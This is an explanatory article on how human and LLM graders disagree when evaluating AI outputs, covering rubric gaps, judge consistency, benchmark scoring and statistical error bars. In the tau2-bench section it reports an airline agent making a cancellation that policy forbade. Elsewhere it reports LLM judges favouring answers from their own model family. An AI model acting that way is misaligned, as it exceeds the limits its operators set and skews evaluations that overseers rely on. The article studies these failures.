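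Nobody can recover the response sets from the forced choices alone. An 80% vote for "no" could come from people who all find both verdicts reasonable but lean towards "no", or from two groups, 80% who would accept only "no" and 20% who would accept only "yes". If the company wants to hold back any reply that at least half of people could reasonably call rude, it should hold this one back in the first case and send it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every response set has its own answer option. A clearly defined option for "both could apply" would achieve this.

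### Choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement

To see how much this matters in practice, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as whether a summary is fluent or consistent with its source. They gave the judges each task in both formats and repeated it ten times per item. They then looked at how well the judges filtered out unwanted outputs and estimated how common a property is. The judges that scored best on forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse in these uses than those that scored best on response sets.

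The loss varied a lot between tasks. On one set of sentence pairs, the judge with the highest Cohen's kappa also estimated frequencies best. On the fluency of summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent, but one forced-choice measure favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose estimate was 28 percentage points more biased.

The human data contained only forced choices, so these results depend on an assumed chance that a person who picked the negative verdict would also have found the positive one reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values taken from the judges, whose values for fluency alone ran from 0.10 to 0.53. When the assumed chance was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets. The 31% is therefore a worst case, and the study can't show how often it applies to real graders.

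The comparison also somewhat favours response sets, because Guerdan and colleagues scored both uses by whether people could reasonably apply a label. That is a sensible aim for a filter that should catch anything arguably toxic. If a team wants to predict which verdict a person will give, forced choices are the right data.

In simulations, lapses of attention did less harm than forced choice. Every judge is compared with the same flawed human verdicts, so lapses change the judges' scores but usually not their ranking. Lapses matter more when a team uses the human verdicts directly to estimate how common something is, especially if they favor one verdict. The model assumes that everyone chooses between two reasonable verdicts in the same way, which is doubtful if, say, cautious maintainers reject when unsure and others accept.

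Graders need not give a response set for every item. Guerdan and colleagues collected both single verdicts and response sets for only 100 items, and could estimate how people choose one verdict from those they find reasonable and select judges almost as well as with complete response sets. The company could ask its maintainers for a verdict on each of 100 patches, and then which verdicts a competent colleague could defend.

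### A regulation with a gap

Experts can split over a single point that a rubric leaves open, as an example from law shows. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners graded the same 15 essay answers to questions modelled on the Thai bar examination. Each had the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's answer. A panel of 26 language models graded the same essays from the same material.

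The regulation combines the correctness of the final answer and the quality of the reasoning into one score. A correct answer with unusable reasoning gets 0 to 1 points out of 10, and a correct answer with good reasoning gets 7 to 8. On one question about a company director's authority, three candidates reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the section of the law that the model answer treats as decisive. The regulation has no rule for how much such an omission should count.

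| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 to 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 to 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 to 6 |

The graders agreed on what the candidates had written but differed over whether the missing section left the reasoning unusable, acceptable or good. Every explanation from the three models in the table named the missing section, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that the examiners also saw the omission.

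These three answers account for most of the examiners' disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha for the examiners was 0.36 on all 15 answers and 0.73 without these three. For the three models in the table it was 0.77 and 0.79. On the other 12 answers, the models were only slightly steadier graders than the examiners, which the figures for all 15 answers don't show on their own.

None of the 26 models consistently agreed with examiner A. Akarajaradwong and colleagues count 22 of them as agreeing with B and C because they gave the three answers an average score of at least 5. That count is a little generous, since B and C gave scores of 6 to 8 and only 16 of the models had averages in that range. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A, giving two of the answers 1 or less but the other 5.5.

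The models' near-consensus doesn't make A wrong. The studies of judge panels found that language models often share errors, and they may share an interpretation in the same way. Teams usually choose the judge closest to the examiners' average, which would make this problem worse. They would end up with a judge that sides with B and C, because those are two of the three examiners. The judge's high agreement score would hide that a qualified examiner would have failed answers it passes.

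The study is small, with one disputed point and one dissenting examiner. The 95% interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. Another sample of examiners might have included no one who graded like A, or a majority who did. The examiners deliberately weren't given practice answers to discuss beforehand, so that the study would show how they grade on their own. A short discussion might have ended the split. The regulation would then still have a gap, but it would be easy to fill.

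### Three judges with the same rulebook

Longer rubrics don't necessarily leave less room for interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three LLM judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec and had them decide whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42.

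In one case, a homeschooling parent asks for a science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change, and the model provides one. o3 found the response compliant because nothing in it was false. Claude found a violation because leaving out two well-established theories made the curriculum less accurate. The judges agreed about what the curriculum contained but disagreed about whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy.

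In another case, a user asks for a family member's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declines. Gemini approved of the refusal, citing a rule that allows a model to push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude found a violation, citing a rule that lets users have their own material transformed. The rulebook supports both verdicts and doesn't clearly rank one rule above the other.

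Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations rather than oversight. They don't give a count, and one of their examples is hard to classify. In it, a user asks how a bank's loan algorithm works, and the model explains a simplified version. o3 found a violation because the response had no disclaimer about financial advice. The printed part of Claude's reasoning doesn't mention the disclaimer rule, so Claude may have judged that it didn't apply or may have missed it. Asking Claude whether the rule applies would help to tell which.

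Some of the disagreement also arose because some judges were stricter than others. Claude flagged 48.1% of responses, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Claude and o3 disagreed on 32.5% of responses, so Claude flagged about 22.5% that o3 did not, and o3 flagged about 10% that Claude did not. Claude was therefore the stricter of the two more than twice as often, although, as Zhang and colleagues say, no judge was always the strict one. The scenarios were designed to set one value against another, so the kappa of 0.42 is probably lower than it would be on everyday requests.

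The way such verdicts are combined can change the result a great deal. Zhang and colleagues looked for scenarios in which all five OpenAI models broke the rules, since that may mean the rules conflict and no response could satisfy them all. Among the scenarios where the models' responses differed most, all five broke the rules in 9.7% if two of the three judges had to flag a response, but in 49.4% if one judge was enough.

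### Criteria that conflict

A rubric can define each criterion clearly and still not determine which answer is better, because it doesn't specify how to weigh the criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers to the question of how to get to campus. Answer A names two travel options and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends a single option in no more than 12 words. A meets two of the four criteria, and B meets the other two. If the criteria A meets have weights of 0.35 each and those B meets have weights of 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin.

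The invoice patch raises the same problem. It stops the crash but breaks the address rule, and the company's rubric doesn't specify a weight for either.

A judge that names a winner in such a case has supplied a trade-off that the rubric left out. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion when the judge doesn't state the trade-off. They tested for it with pairs of short answers to simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers. A program could check each answer against five pass-or-fail criteria. In some pairs, each answer passed at least one criterion that the other failed, so the criteria conflicted.

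When the prompt gave no rule for settling the trade-off, the reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of 400 presentations of these conflicts. It had assessed all five criteria correctly in 153 of the 176, so misreading was rarely the reason. It gave no premise for its choice in 119 cases. When the prompt included the rule that an answer wins only if it is better on some criterion and worse on none, the model picked a winner in none of the 400. The output format also changed, which may explain part of the difference, but the model could withhold a verdict when it had a rule for doing so.

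Weaker judges traded criteria off against each other even when the prompt forbade it. Six open-weight models without extended reasoning received the correct result for every criterion and the same strict rule. They made no mistakes on pairs without a conflict, but still picked winners in 9 to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases a model chose the same answer after the two answers swapped places, and that answer always won on more criteria, even though the prompt explicitly banned deciding by counting criteria. Similar models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments.

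An unsupported verdict may still be the one most people would give. In a separate set of human comparisons on four criteria, Pan and colleagues explicitly assumed that no criterion could count more than twice as much as another. This settled conflicts in which three criteria favoured one answer and the fourth favoured the other. The resulting verdicts contradicted people's overall choice in only 3.9% of cases, compared with 0.9% where no criterion conflicted, so most people apparently side with three criteria against one. But if a judge adds such an assumption without saying so, a reader can't tell whether the verdict came from the rubric or the judge, and so can't challenge the weighting.

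Stating the trade-off doesn't remove disagreement about the criteria themselves. Pan and colleagues also studied comparisons in which four people rated pairs of answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and chose an overall winner. The strict rule contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6% of cases when applied to that person's own ratings, but in 28.8% when applied to the average ratings of the other three. Both figures cover only cases in which the criteria didn't conflict under the rule, so the weights could not explain the contradictions. People disagreed about which answer was more helpful or truthful, and no rule for combining the criteria would have settled that.

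### One correct label, or several?

The standard way to validate a judge is to collect several human verdicts on each item and reduce them to one reference label, usually by majority vote. This treats minority verdicts as errors, and many researchers object that it discards information.

One argument for a single label is that many decisions allow only one outcome. The company either merges the invoice patch or doesn't. People affected by a decision also have a claim to equal treatment. A bar candidate whose answer gets 1 from one examiner and 7 from another has reason to complain, even if both examiners were thoughtful. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe a similar case from 2014, when the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two independent committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

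Some minority verdicts are wrong. If a maintainer rejects the patch because he thinks the export still crashes, he has misread it, and recording his verdict as a legitimate perspective would be a mistake. Anthropic's two-expert standard is useful because expecting agreement pushes teams to find such errors and write clear criteria.

In their 2015 article *Truth Is a Lie*, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that the assumption of one correct label per item is a myth, and that disagreement can be a sign of an unclear item or a poor set of labels as well as a careless grader. In 2022 Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for disagreement that isn't error, and argued that researchers should preserve it when they build datasets and train and evaluate models.

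There is good evidence that reasonable verdicts can differ. In 2019 Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski studied disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another. The disagreement often persisted when they collected more verdicts or gave people more context. If it had been mostly noise, more verdicts should have made a single answer stand out.

Majority labels can also distort totals. If 40% of people find each of 100 replies demeaning, the majority label is "not demeaning" every time, and the reported rate of demeaning replies is zero. The company would not learn that each reply was likely to offend two in five customers.

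People who disagree about whether to use a single label are often answering different questions. A single label works for deciding on a patch and for factual mistakes. Separate verdicts are better for checking a judge or a rubric, because a majority label doesn't show whether the vote was 9 to 1 or 6 to 4. A team can usually have both by keeping every verdict and deriving a single one when it has to act.

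Keeping every verdict still leaves open whose interpretation should count. *Jury Learning* (Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers state which groups of people should decide a disputed item, and in what proportions, and then have a model predict that jury's verdict. This produces one label without implying that everyone agrees. It also lets others criticize the choice of jury, whereas an ordinary majority vote leaves the decision to whoever happened to be hired as graders.

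### Signs that the rubric is the cause

A rubric may allow more than one reasonable verdict if graders split into the same groups on item after item. Suppose four maintainers review ten patches that fix the reported bug but break an unwritten rule. Two accept all ten and two reject all ten. A maintainer who chose at random would give ten identical verdicts only about once in 500 times, so this pattern is very unlikely to be noise. It suggests that the two pairs interpret the rubric differently and that each applies its interpretation consistently.

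Graders should also split into camps only where the rubric is unclear. A maintainer who is generally severe will reject more patches of every kind. In the Thai study, Examiner A averaged 5.5 on the 12 undisputed answers, less than a point below B and C, but 1.3 on the three disputed answers, where B and C averaged 6.7 and 7.2. General severity can't explain a gap that grows from under one point to more than five.

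Another sign is that graders agree on the facts but classify them differently. The company can ask each maintainer to write down what the patch does before giving a verdict. If both write that it exports the invoice with a blank address line, but one calls this a complete fix and the other an incomplete one, more careful reading won't resolve the disagreement. If only one mentions the blank line, the other may have missed it and should look again before the company decides the rubric is at fault.

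The split should also persist among experts who have the same information. Disagreement between crowd workers may only mean that some of them lack the knowledge the task requires. If experienced maintainers still disagree after reading each other's reasons, ignorance and oversight are unlikely to be the cause. The most direct evidence that the rubric allows both verdicts comes when a maintainer rejects the patch but concedes that a colleague could reasonably accept it. A forced choice doesn't record this, so the company has to ask maintainers whether the other verdict would also be reasonable.

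These signs are much weaker if the graders had different instructions or information. A judge that wasn't given the address rule will also disagree with the maintainer consistently, and only on certain patches.

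## When are graders measuring different things?

Two consistent graders can disagree because they have different evidence or answer different questions. In the invoice example, the judge doesn't have the address rule, and the tests check only whether the export finishes. The company can test for this by giving both graders the same evidence and the same narrow question, then checking whether they still disagree. A grader can also be consistent but bad at its task, so the company shouldn't assume that each grader is right about something.

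### A cancellation the airline doesn't allow

In one case from Im's November 2026 study of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop, a customer asked the airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy forbade the cancellation, but the agent canceled anyway and the conversation ended politely. The benchmark's own scoring failed the agent because the final database was wrong. An LLM judge read the conversation and passed the agent. A short program, here called the write check, checked only whether the task called for a database change and whether the agent made one. It reported a change that should not have happened.

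The study covers 2,160 episodes, each a single customer's request from start to finish. Two agents worked on 90 tasks, with 24 episodes per task, and four graders scored every episode. The fourth was the same judge with the policy document added to its prompt.

The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, graded each episode twice and gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of them. It agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. The judge was more lenient in nearly all the conflicts, passing 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed (92.3%) and failing only 17 that the benchmark passed.

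Inconsistency in the judge's verdicts can't explain its disagreement with the benchmark. The reported figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.8 between the judge's two sets of verdicts, but only 0.07 between the judge and the benchmark.

### Which grader matched people?

To find out which graders were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing the graders' verdicts. For each episode, they judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. The table gives each grader's agreement with the final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes. The last row shows the agreement a grader would get by passing every episode.

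| Grader | Evidence it uses | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision on changing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's scoring | Correct final database and required actions | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| LLM judge | Conversation and log of the agent's actions | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| LLM judge with policy | The same, plus the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Write check | Whether a change was due and whether one occurred | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
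| Passing everything | None | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

Im concludes that the graders are separate instruments that measure different properties. The table supports this for the benchmark's scoring and the write check, which are both well above the last row on two questions and below it on policy. The judge is within two points of the last row on all three questions, so there is little evidence that it measured any of these properties. It gave only one verdict per episode, and might have done better if Im had asked it each question separately.

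The two people identified 11 episodes in which the agent made a forbidden change, like the cancellation. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. The benchmark's scoring and the write check both caught all 11. The write check was guaranteed to do so, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for no changes, and the write check flags every such change.

The 53 episodes in which people judged the decision about changing data to be wrong are a fairer test. The benchmark's scoring marked 40 of them as failures, the write check 24 and the judge 8. In most of the episodes the write check missed, a change was due but was made with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

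The benchmark's scoring also misses some policy violations, because it ignores how the agent reached the final state. Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), whom Im cites, studied the same airline tasks and found that 8 to 17% of the agents' changes to data broke the policy even though the final database was correct.

### Does more information help?

Missing evidence doesn't explain this judge's errors. Giving the judge the policy it had lacked raised agreement on handling the request by about 4 points and had no significant effect on the other two questions. The judge's input had also left out parts of long conversations in 57 of the 120 episodes, so Im tested the judge with the complete text. It still passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes, and all 11 when it also had the policy.

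A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did change its verdicts when given the policy. Without the policy, Sol passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes and failed 11 of the 55 episodes that people considered correct on all three questions. With it, Sol failed all 11 forbidden changes but also failed 40 of those 55 episodes. Its agreement with people on handling the request fell from 73.7% to 58.0%. A test using only the forbidden changes would have given Sol a perfect score with the policy and missed the increase in failures among the episodes people considered correct.

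Sol may have started failing agents for small policy deviations that people were willing to forgive. The study didn't test this, but it is plausible given how the two people had defined compliance.

### How the two people agreed on their labels

At first, the two people agreed on whether an episode complied with policy in 65.0% of cases, with a kappa of 0.317. They had planned to hold one meeting about the criteria if agreement was low. At the meeting, they decided that an episode complies if its final state does, even if the agent made a mistake earlier and corrected it. They then independently relabelled all 120 episodes for compliance. Raw agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell slightly to 0.306.

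The new criterion led both people to answer "compliant" more often, which made chance agreement more likely and kept kappa from rising. Based on the reported figures, chance agreement rose from about 0.49 to 0.63. The two people's agreement exceeded chance by 0.16 out of a possible 0.51 before the meeting and by 0.11 out of a possible 0.37 afterwards, which is nearly the same share. AC1, whose chance term shrinks as verdicts become more lopsided, rose from 0.315 to 0.595.

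The meeting reduced the number of conflicts from 42 to 31, which helps if a team needs one label per episode. But it also changed what the graders measure. They now judge whether the outcome complies, which is a narrower question than whether the agent followed the policy, so an agent that breaks a rule and then repairs the damage passes. The new agreement figure of 74.2% is for the narrower question.

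The two people settled the remaining conflicts, 80 labels on 62 episodes in all, in a second meeting and wrote down a reason for each decision. Im kept the original labels and repeated the analysis using only those the two had agreed on independently. The judge still did worse on handling requests and changing data than the benchmark's scoring and the write check did. The graders' order on policy compliance changed, so Im doesn't rank them on that question.

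The main weakness is that Im was one of the two labellers and the other worked at the same company. Hiding the graders' verdicts reduced the risk of bias, but Im still knew what the study was looking for. The study also included only eleven forbidden changes, and all the agents and judges came from OpenAI, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

### Reporting an error is different from making it

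Graders can also read the same text and answer different questions about it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdraws a conclusion from the paper's earlier June 2026 version. That version found that AI agents "hallucinate" more when they can read everything their teammates write, apparently because false information spreads between them.

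The outputs behind the June version no longer exist, so Rodrigues re-scored a later run of the experiment. In the experiment, three agents plan a trip, and the booking agent's instructions name the wrong destination. The original judge compared each output with six facts about the trip and flagged any statement incompatible with one. It flagged 28.9% of facts when the agents exchanged no messages and 55.4% when they saw all of each other's outputs.

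The original judge counted sentences like "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" as hallucinations, although an agent that writes this has noticed an error. In October 2026, three judges from different developers relabelled every fact. For each output, they recorded whether it asserted a wrong value, attributed a wrong value to another source, gave the correct value or didn't mention the fact.

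When Rodrigues counted both asserted and attributed errors, the three judges reproduced most of the original effect, an increase of 20.0 points. When Rodrigues counted only asserted errors, the result was a decrease of 2.1 points (interval −4.6 to +0.4). The other two agents produced 50 outputs after seeing the booking agent's messages. By the judges' majority verdict, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and none asserted it.

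Reporting alone could produce the effect. The booking agent's two teammates wrote five-eighths of the graded outputs. If all of those outputs mentioned both the wrong destination and its airport, which are two of the six facts, the flagged share would rise by 5/8 × 2/6, or 20.8 percentage points. The actual contribution was 20.4 points.

A more capable judge wouldn't have fixed this, since the three new judges found the same increase when they answered the original question. More trials wouldn't have helped either, because the experiment varied whether agents could read their teammates' messages, and agents that can read them mention their teammates' errors more often. A team that used this score to choose between agents would favour those that don't mention conflicts.

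No person has yet checked the new labels, and the main result rests on only ten trials in which the agents shared their outputs. Further trials in November, graded by two Claude models, gave less clear results. Asserted errors fell by 5.1 points when both models had to identify an error for it to count, but rose by 1.6 points when one was enough. Some false information may therefore spread between agents, but far less than the original result of 26.5 points implied.

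### What "safe" means to different judges

A single word in a rubric can also cover several properties. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (May 2026), Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues had six LLM judges answer six yes-or-no questions about a chatbot's responses to 356 requests. Of these, 300 asked for regulated advice or automated decisions, for example about credit scores or hiring, and 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the judges for the English responses, with raw agreement in brackets.

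| Question about the response | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Does it consider cultural cues? | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

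The 0.40 for refusals of advice is mainly due to their rarity, but rarity doesn't explain the result for safety, where about a quarter of all pairs of verdicts conflicted.

Much of the disagreement over safety seems to come from one judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges rated most of it safe. The study found almost exactly the raw agreement that would result if five judges passed every response and the sixth failed 79% of them. Whether a response contains something harmful and whether a chatbot should be answering are both reasonable questions, but a majority vote would discard Haiku's answer to the second.

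The two columns also show that judges' agreement on one kind of request may not carry over to another. A team that checked its judges on violent requests might reasonably trust their safety verdicts, then find that the judges agree no better than chance on financial advice. The pattern was similar in the other five languages, with alphas for the safety of advice between −0.04 and −0.01. The reported figures for French and Farsi are identical on all six questions about advice, probably because of a copying error.

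A judge may interpret the same question differently from one response to the next. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes took "explanation" to mean giving reasons and sometimes to mean giving evidence. In one case it called the English version of a response safe but the Hindi version unsafe for lacking warnings, which the English version also lacked. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was closest to what people would call safe.

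### Passing the tests and being accepted

The tests and the maintainer in the invoice example measure different things, and METR studied how often such verdicts differ. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades patches with tests. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the patches. The main analysis used the patches that passed the tests and counted the rest as rejected. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, though they could sometimes have guessed.

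The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written patches that METR included for comparison, although their projects had already accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 points below the test scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment.

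The adjustment assumes that the maintainers' inconsistency affects human and AI patches equally. If they recognised some human patches as already accepted, 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so pytest may have higher standards or that maintainer may be stricter.

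The choice of grader also greatly affects estimates of what a model can do. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when tests graded the work but 8 minutes when maintainers did. These figures are rough because the benchmark has a narrow range of task lengths. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, since they had only one attempt and no feedback.

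The opposite conflict occurs when tests are too strict and reject valid patches. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task whose tests require a function with a particular name that isn't needed to solve the problem, so many valid patches fail. In a small, non-random check of 27 problems, METR's maintainers found only one where the tests had rejected valid patches.

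A maintainer's approval doesn't always mean that a patch does what it was meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 accepted patches that coding agents had written to make software faster. Nine produced no significant improvement or made the software slower. In most cases the tests accepted with the patch also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown whether the patch helped.

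*SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark that combines patches with machine-checked proofs, lists what a positive verdict from each grader establishes and what it doesn't. For example, a grader may find that a patch behaves the same way as a proven program, but both may still do something other than what the user asked for. The company could describe the limits of its own graders in the same way. It could note that passing its tests means the export finishes, but not that the office can send the invoice.

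### Do scores follow the property or the grader?

Asking a judge to score properties separately helps only if the judge can distinguish them. A judge that scores a patch for correctness and readability may base both scores on one overall impression, which psychologists call a halo effect. The multitrait-multimethod test, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959, can detect this. It measures at least two properties with at least two methods and compares the correlations. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) expresses the idea by writing an observed result as the sum of a property effect, a method effect and random error.

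Suppose the company's judge and its maintainers each score 200 patches for correctness and readability. The diagonal of this invented table shows correlations between two rounds of scoring by the same grader.

| | Judge: correct | Judge: readable | Maintainers: correct | Maintainers: readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 0.90 | | | |
| Judge: readable | 0.75 | 0.90 | | |
| Maintainers: correct | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.85 | |
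| Maintainers: readable | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

If scores depend mainly on the property being graded, the judge's and the maintainers' scores for the same property should correlate strongly. They correlate at only 0.35 for correctness and 0.40 for readability. These correlations should also be higher than the correlation between one grader's correctness and readability scores. They are slightly higher than that correlation for the maintainers (0.30) but much lower than it for the judge (0.75). The judge's scores therefore seem to depend more on the judge than on the property.

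Noise can't explain the weak correlation between the judge and the maintainers. With repeat correlations of 0.90 and 0.85, their correctness scores could correlate at up to √(0.90 × 0.85), or 0.87.

The 0.75 alone would not show a halo effect, because correct patches might really tend to be readable. The maintainers' 0.30 is evidence against that explanation, but they could be exaggerating the contrast between the two properties. To check, the company could again edit some patches, this time making the code harder to read without changing what it does, and see whether the judge's correctness scores fall.

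The methods also have to be really different. As the Stanford AIMS Lab points out, if every benchmark uses multiple-choice questions, the test can't separate the effect of the format from that of the property being measured. Two LLM judges that share errors pose the same problem.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared its own personality questionnaire for language models with a standard one. Both rely on questionnaire answers, so agreement between them can't show whether a model behaves as it describes itself. The researchers therefore also compared the answers with people's ratings of how the models responded to other prompts, and found the gap named in the title. With only 25 models, such correlations are imprecise. A correlation of 0.50, for example, would have a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.75.

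## When do conflicting results reflect a real difference in capability?

If the company's tests favour agent A and its maintainers favour agent B, the agents may have different strengths, or one of the graders may be misleading. When two organisations publish different scores for the same agent, the cause is often how they ran the agent rather than how they graded it.

### When every grader scores every system

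Suppose grader 1 gives agent A 70 points and agent B 60. Grader 2 then scores the same outputs, with two possible results.

| | Agent A | Agent B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Grader 2, if only more severe | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Grader 2, if there is an interaction | 55 | 60 | −5 |

If grader 1 scores agent A 10 points above agent B and grader 2 gives A 60 and B 50, the graders differ only in severity and agree on A's 10-point lead. If grader 2 instead gives A 55 and B 60, the gap between the agents depends on the grader, which is called a grader-by-system interaction. Averaging the two graders' scores would then put A ahead by 2.5 points and hide their disagreement about which agent is better.

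The company can tell these cases apart only if both graders score both agents. If grader 2, the stricter one, scored only A and grader 1 scored only B, both agents would get 60.

With only two graders, we also can't tell which one is unusual. Grader 1 may score A too high, or grader 2 may score B too high. A third grader with no connection to either agent would help settle this.

### An error bar for the gap

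An apparent interaction may be noise, so the company needs to know how precise each gap is. Suppose both agents attempt the same 100 bugs. They both fix 55 of them, A alone fixes another 15 and B alone another 5, so A scores 70 and B scores 60. For each bug, the company subtracts B's mark from A's. The result is +1 for 15 bugs, −1 for 5 and 0 for the other 80, and the average is 0.10. The standard error of that average is

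SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of bugs. Here s is 0.44, so the standard error is 4.4 points and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about 1.5 to 18.5 points. If the company treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of bugs, the standard error would be 6.7 points and the interval would run from −3 to 23, so A might not be ahead at all.

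Pairing helps because both agents tend to fail on the same hard bugs, so the differences between their scores vary less than the scores themselves. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends that reports comparing models include the paired differences and their standard errors. Its formula for related questions applies when, for example, several bugs come from the same project.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much precision an evaluator can gain by comparing two models question by question (pairing) and averaging over repeated runs. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half would have to differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. Averaging helps because a model often answers the same question differently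 each time, and Wang found that this variation usually exceeds the variation from the choice of questions. But an error bar based only on reruns of the same questions is too narrow, because another equally good set of questions might have suited one model better.

The company can calculate an error bar for the interaction in the same way. For each bug, it takes A's lead according to grader 1 and subtracts A's lead according to grader 2. In the example, these differences average 15 points. If the 95% interval for that average excludes zero, the graders probably disagree about the gap on bugs of this kind.

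Even a paired error bar applies only to the judge and prompt that produced the scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, in two applications, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than ones that allowed for choices such as the judge and prompt. The corrected errors were about two to three times as large.

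### Favouritism toward related models

An LLM judge may overrate answers from its own model or from other models by the same developer. Higher scores for those answers than for rival models' answers don't prove this, because those answers may really be better.

*Who Judges Matters* shows how misleading that comparison can be. Judges from four families of open-weight models compared pairs of answers from the same four families, with each pair shown in both orders. The table gives the share of comparisons that each of two families won, counting a tie as half a win.

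| Family | Wins according to its own judge | Other families' wins according to that judge | Its wins according to the other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

The sound way to test whether a judge favors its own model family is to compare its scores with other judges' scores for the same answers. By that test, the Qwen and Yi families each gained 7.6 points from having their own judge. Comparing one judge's scores across families is misleading here. Only the Qwen judge looks biased, because it gave its own family 16 points more than the others while the Yi judge gave its own family no advantage, but the other judges also scored Qwen's answers high and Yi's low.

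All four families gained between 3.4 and 8.4 points, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for which answers people preferred. The average gain of 6.7 points was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of a well-known leaderboard, so favouritism of this size could easily change the ranking.

Judges may prefer familiar text. Answers from a judge's own model family were more predictable to it, and adjusting for this reduced the preference for them by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since predictable text could differ in other ways.

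Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, applied the same kind of test to medical answers. Eight models from four developers answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. All eight models favoured their own answers, including some whose answers the panel ranked among the weakest. The preference was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions, when the models ranked conversations with simulated patients. Revealing the models' names reduced the preference slightly.

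Holding the answer fixed removes differences in quality, but it can't show whether a judge favors its own style or its own opinions. A model that has learned a wrong dose will recommend it when answering and approve of it when judging. Both preferences tilt the result towards the judge's own model.

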